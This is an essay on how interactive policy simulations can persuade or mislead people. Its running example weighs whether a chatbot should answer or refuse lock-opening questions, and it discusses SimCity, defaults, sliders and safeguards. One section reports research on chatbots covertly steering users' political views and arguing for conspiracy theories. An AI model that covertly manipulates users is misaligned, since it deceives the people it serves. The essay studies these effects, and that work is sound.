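| Assumptions | Monthly cost of answering | Monthly cost of refusing | Better rule |
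|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% are burglars | 200,000 | 999,000 | Answer |
| 2% are burglars | 4,000,000 | 980,000 | Refuse |
| 2%, and four in five refused burglars find the instructions elsewhere | 4,000,000 | 4,180,000 | Answer |
| 2%, and one in 100 harmless people has an emergency, which makes a refusal cost 500 points | 4,000,000 | 5,870,200 | Answer |

When the simulated people are LLM agents, assumptions about their behavior are especially easy to miss because nobody wrote them down. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested such agents on tasks including games with a preselected option. If the agents accept preselected options more readily than people do, a simulation could overstate how many users will keep a chatbot's default setting.

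When people adapt to a rule, the time span a simulation covers can change which rule looks better. Suppose refusals stop 90% of the burglars for three months, until word spreads about how to phrase the question, and only 10% after that. Under the second analyst's other assumptions, refusing saves 2.62 million points a month at first and then loses 580,000 a month. The early savings run out after about 16 and a half months, so refusing looks better than answering on a one-year chart but worse on a two-year chart.

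The best plan would be to refuse for three months and then start answering, but users can't discover this if the simulator applies one rule for the whole run. Similarly, they can choose to have the chatbot explain how to open a lock but not how to hide the traces only if the designer thought to include that option. Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can also steer people's choices, as adding a third patient did in the Covid-19 study by Heydari and colleagues.

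Users learn from a simulation's score which outcomes to care about. The Avery Review describes Magnasanti, a city that Vincent Ocasla built in the computer game SimCity solely to maximize its population. By Ocasla's account, 6 million people lived there for 50,000 simulated years. The city would look like a success to a user who saw only its population, but it had no schools, hospitals or fire stations, and its inhabitants lived to about 50.

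### Arguments that players discover

In *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, Bogost (2008) uses the term procedural rhetoric for "the practice of using processes persuasively". A game designer can make an argument through what the game's rules permit and reward, as an essayist does through sentences.

*Take Back Illinois*, which Bogost designed for the Illinois House Republicans' 2004 election campaign, is a clear example. In one part, players send sick citizens to medical offices and have to raise public health to a target within a year. They can also change the maximum damages courts award for harm such as pain and suffering. If the maximum stays high, so do doctors' insurance premiums, and doctors start to leave the state. Their offices go dark, and untreated patients infect their neighbors. Players can't win without lowering the maximum.

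Readers of a leaflet with the same message might ask whether doctors really move because of insurance premiums. In the game, a setting that the player controls makes the office go dark, so the party's claim looks like something that happened. Players may try several settings, keep the one that works and feel that they found the answer themselves. Bogost considers this kind of discovery characteristic of procedural rhetoric.

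Bogost argues that players come to understand the party's position and can then reject it, and he denies that the game brainwashes anyone. Rejecting the position is easier when players know that a party paid for the game. A company's simulation of its own chatbot rule would look more like a neutral calculator, and people might not think of it as an argument.

Bogost offers examples but no measurements, so it is uncertain whether discovering a point persuades people more than a plain statement of it. Sicart, a critic of the theory, questions whether procedural rhetoric can address moral and political issues, particularly in multiplayer games. The climate studies don't resolve this uncertainty. En-ROADS users were more confident than the screenshot group but judged real policies much the same way. Political values shifted slightly after World Climate, but there was no control group to confirm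 that the simulation caused the change.

Researchers could test whether people are less willing to reconsider a conclusion they reached by using a simulation. Two groups would get the same numbers and the same conclusion, but one group would read the conclusion and the other would find it by moving a slider. Both groups would then hear a strong objection. If the slider group were less willing to reconsider, a company would have a good reason to present the effects of its rule in a table instead.

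### What SimCity takes for granted

SimCity is the best-known case of a simulation with disputed assumptions. In *Seductions of Sim* (1994), Starr recalls complaining that the game seemed biased against neighborhoods that mix homes and businesses. Starr's eleven-year-old daughter said, "It's just the way the game works." A colleague at the White House had recently said something similar about the model that the Congressional Budget Office would use to judge health care plans.

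According to Starr, SimCity assumes that a city exports 70% of its industrial output and that its own residents consume 70% of what its commercial businesses produce. A small city in the game has few residents to buy things, so it has to begin with industry. This makes it difficult for players to build a university town or a resort, and they could conclude that real cities work the same way.

The game's designer, Will Wright, told Starr that the models exaggerate effects on purpose, because players would not notice many of them at their real size. When asked about controversial choices, such as how taxes affect growth, Wright said, "We go for game play". That is sensible for entertainment, but in a consultation on an AI rule, exaggerating the effect of each setting would make trade-offs look much sharper than they are.

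Wright drew on the work of Jay Forrester, an engineer who published a computer model of cities in 1969. According to Glitch, Kevin Baker objects that Forrester's model was full of negative assumptions about poor residents and left out neighborhoods, roads and racial conflict. Starr notes that it was also not based on empirical evidence. A later edition of SimCity had a different political lesson. Librande, one of its designers, told The New Republic that the team wanted players to feel that cities make progress only if someone is actively involved in them. Players who enjoyed that edition may have gained more faith in government, but they had learned the team's beliefs rather than what happens in real cities.

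### Defaults, sliders and charts

Researchers have measured the effect of a starting setting more thoroughly than that of any other design choice. A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, reported by Columbia Business School, covered 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted choices by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, a large effect for such a small change, but the results varied greatly between studies.

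The average is probably too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges, changes in how a choice is presented, might be much less effective than people have thought. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that selective publication alone would have raised the average effect across all kinds of nudges to 0.96 standard deviations. P-hacking, adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant, apparently lowered it to 0.53, removing 54% of the exaggeration. These figures imply a true average of about 0.17. Defaults may well do better than the average nudge, but a designer shouldn't count on 0.68.

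A slider's starting position affects people's answers even though, unlike with a preselected option, they have to move the slider to give almost any answer. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment in which half of the participants dragged a slider and half clicked on buttons, all from the same starting point. The slider group's answers were closer to that point, even for moral judgments. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* suggests that this happens because dragging past an option draws attention to it and makes people more likely to choose it. The effect disappeared when people clicked directly on their answer. *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys* (Maineri, Bison and Luijkx, 2021) also found that the handle's initial position affected answers in two surveys of University of Trento students, with 6,343 and 4,124 respondents.

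In the closest test to a policy simulator, *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (2017), participants set several parts of a public budget with sliders. Each slider started at the estimated 2016 budget, and on every slider more answers fell at the starting value than anywhere else. Some participants may have chosen that value because they approved of the existing budget, but since everyone started from the same place, it is impossible to tell from the data how many did.

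Evidence on charts is less consistent. In the investment experiments by Gaba and colleagues, replacing text with bar charts moved people's choices in opposite directions, and many participants trusted a false warning over the correct figures in the chart.

The scale of a chart could also mislead, even when the chart is accurate. Suppose one rule wrongly refuses 50,000 people and another refuses 45,000. The second bar is a tenth shorter than the first if the axis starts at zero, but only a sixth as tall if it starts at 44,000. Testing both versions would show designers how much the scale affects people's choice of rule.

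### Covert and open persuasion by a chatbot

An experiment with chatbots gives some idea of how covert steering compares with open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot during that time. The third group then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

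Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The effect of the covert arguments is barely distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. But this explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect on people who did encounter one was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also much shorter. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Even so, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

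A simulator in a public consultation wouldn't have the same problem reaching people, because everyone who takes part sees its numbers. Its influence could also be harder to notice, since a burglar share of 2% instead of 0.1% doesn't look like an argument. So the small effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot is little reassurance about simulators. The large effect of the open conversation doesn't apply to them either, because a chart can't answer a person's particular objections as a chatbot can.

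In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 6,923 people and traced AI's advantage over expert persuaders to how quickly it supplied large amounts of information. A simulator that fills the screen with new figures after every click might persuade users more for the same reason, whether or not the figures are right.

### Manipulation, error and simplification

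*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. An analyst who believes that 2% of the people asking about locks are burglars, and shows how the estimate was made, is persuading. But if a company has already decided to refuse these questions, and its analyst runs two models and publishes only the one that supports the decision, the analyst is manipulating people, even though every number in the published model is an honest estimate.

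The same 2% can appear on the screen through honest error, for example if an analyst takes the figure from a study of another chatbot with very different users. In *The Simple Societies of Complex Models*, Bier observes that models are often used far outside the areas they were designed for, with little thought about their assumptions.

Every simulation has to simplify, because a model that left nothing out would be as hard to understand as the world. Omitting a detail becomes a problem when including it would change which rule looks best. The brand of each lock can probably be left out harmlessly, but omitting emergencies reverses the second analyst's result, so a designer who knows about them should include them.

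The same tool can cause more than one of these problems. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* describes a simulation of policies for the Covid-19 pandemic. Before releasing the simulation, the company commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that policymakers might trust the results too much because a simulation provides a "veneer of precision and objectivity". It also warned that they might adjust the parameters until they got the result they wanted.

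False information can persuade people about as well as true information. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued for it or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and arguing against it was not consistently more effective. Later corrections reversed the increases in belief, so a company that finds a mistake in its simulation after a consultation should tell the participants and ask for their views again.

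### Safeguards and the people who can use them

Publishing the code lets outsiders check that the screen shows what the formulas produce. A programmer could find a hidden penalty or a misplaced decimal point, but couldn't tell whether the 2% in the lock model was right without access to the private conversations. Reading an unfamiliar program can take days, so this safeguard mostly helps researchers and well-funded critics.

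Open code also has a drawback. Salesforce worried that governments might alter its simulation to justify decisions, so it asked people for their name, affiliation and purpose before giving them the code. It also kept interactive controls off the public website. Omitting them may be wise for a pandemic model, but a consultation that did the same would no longer offer the public an interactive simulation.

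A list of assumptions is easier to use. Salesforce published a "simulation card" listing its model's data, limits and intended uses. People can read a short list in a few minutes, but they will probably skip a long one, as participants in budget consultations seem to have done with many of the numbers they saw. The most useful entries are those that could reverse the result. People can understand "Refusing is better only if more than one person in 201 is a burglar" without training, though few will know whether it is true.

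Letting users change the assumptions goes further. SimHealth, a game about American health policy, allowed this and also asked players to choose the values by which their policies would be judged. Starr liked the idea but found that no setting could change the game's assumption that more liberty meant less equality, and vice versa. In the lock simulator, users could change the share of burglars but not the rule that every refusal of a harmless request counts the same. Some would also move the slider until the result supported what they already believed.

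Starr recommends many models instead of one, "to discourage faith in any one". Participants who saw both lock models side by side would learn at once, without any mathematics, that the answer depends on who counts as a burglar. However, the second model would take weeks to build. If the company's own staff build both, the models may omit the same things. Neither analyst counted emergencies, for instance. It would be better to pay a critic of the company's preferred rule to choose the second model's assumptions.

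Randomizing the starting position of a slider takes no skill or time from participants. A statistician can then estimate how strongly the starting position pulls on answers and remove its effect. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) does this with a simple model:

reported answer = (1 − λ) × intended answer + λ × starting position

Here λ is the strength of the pull, which ranges from 0 (no pull) to nearly 1. Suppose people who start at 20 give an average answer of 52, and people who start at 80 give an average of 64. The starting positions differ by 60 and the average answers by 12, so λ is 12 / 60, or 0.2. The intended average is then (52 − 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 60, and the other group's figures give the same result.

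The method assumes that people have an intended answer before they touch the slider, but someone who has never thought about chatbot refusals may not have one. The method also corrects only for the slider's starting position, so it would not fix a bad estimate of the burglars' share.

A designer can avoid the problem by giving sliders no starting position. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026), a study of how people read charts, used a slider whose handle appeared only when the participant clicked on it. A simulator could do the same and show no results until the first click. Starting every slider in the middle is a worse option because it would probably pull people toward moderate answers.

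### Three preconditions and a right to object

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, which Luo, Arora and Guirado presented in April 2026, sets three conditions for using large simulations with LLM agents to inform policy. They argue that simulations can cause harm through misuse as well as honest error, and that nothing reliably prevents either.

Developers and policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results. Past discrimination affects the data, and a flawed result can become the accepted baseline once it enters the official record. For example, a chatbot filter that misreads a dialect would wrongly log many of its speakers' requests as malicious. A simulation based on those logs would then seem to justify refusing those speakers more often. Luo, Arora and Guirado want developers to check such simulations against what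 members of the group report, and to state which behavior the simulations can't capture.

Their second condition is that nobody should simulate a population unless its members take part, from choosing the scenarios to interpreting the results. They count any conflict between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. This seems too strong. The people who take part may be unusual or mistaken, so it is better to treat a conflict as a reason to investigate.

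The third condition is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the results. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected should have a formal way to contest it. The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test whether they prevent harm. Its proposals are fairly specific, so they would be easy to try.

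Independent validators of the lock model could reread the 2,000 conversations without knowing which rule the company prefers, and compare the model's forecasts with a month-long trial of each rule. This would take trained staff, months of work and access that only the company can grant. Velez and colleagues recommend outside audits of a chatbot's replies to check for covert persuasion. A simple simulator is easier to audit in one respect, because it has a limited number of settings and an auditor can run them all.

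An independent institution gains power of its own, however. Starr describes how the CBO's estimates could doom a health care proposal, even though few people in Washington understood the model behind them. If one institute validated every company's simulations, its assumptions about harm would influence all their rules. Having several validators would reduce this risk but cost more.

Of the safeguards, the right to contest a simulation depends least on technical skill. Luo, Arora and Guirado point out that legislators, officials and community members often can't question how a model works, so the model replaces their judgment. But a woman who spent a night on the street because a chatbot wouldn't help her open her own door can object that the model counts her night as one point, without knowing how the model works.

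She still has to learn that the model exists, find out where to complain and spend an evening doing it, which most people won't do. A tenants' association with one paid analyst could object on behalf of thousands, and the company could be required to rerun the model with the association's figures and publish the result. If one in 100 harmless people had an emergency like hers, and refusing each of them subtracted 500 points, answering would score higher than refusing in the second analyst's model.
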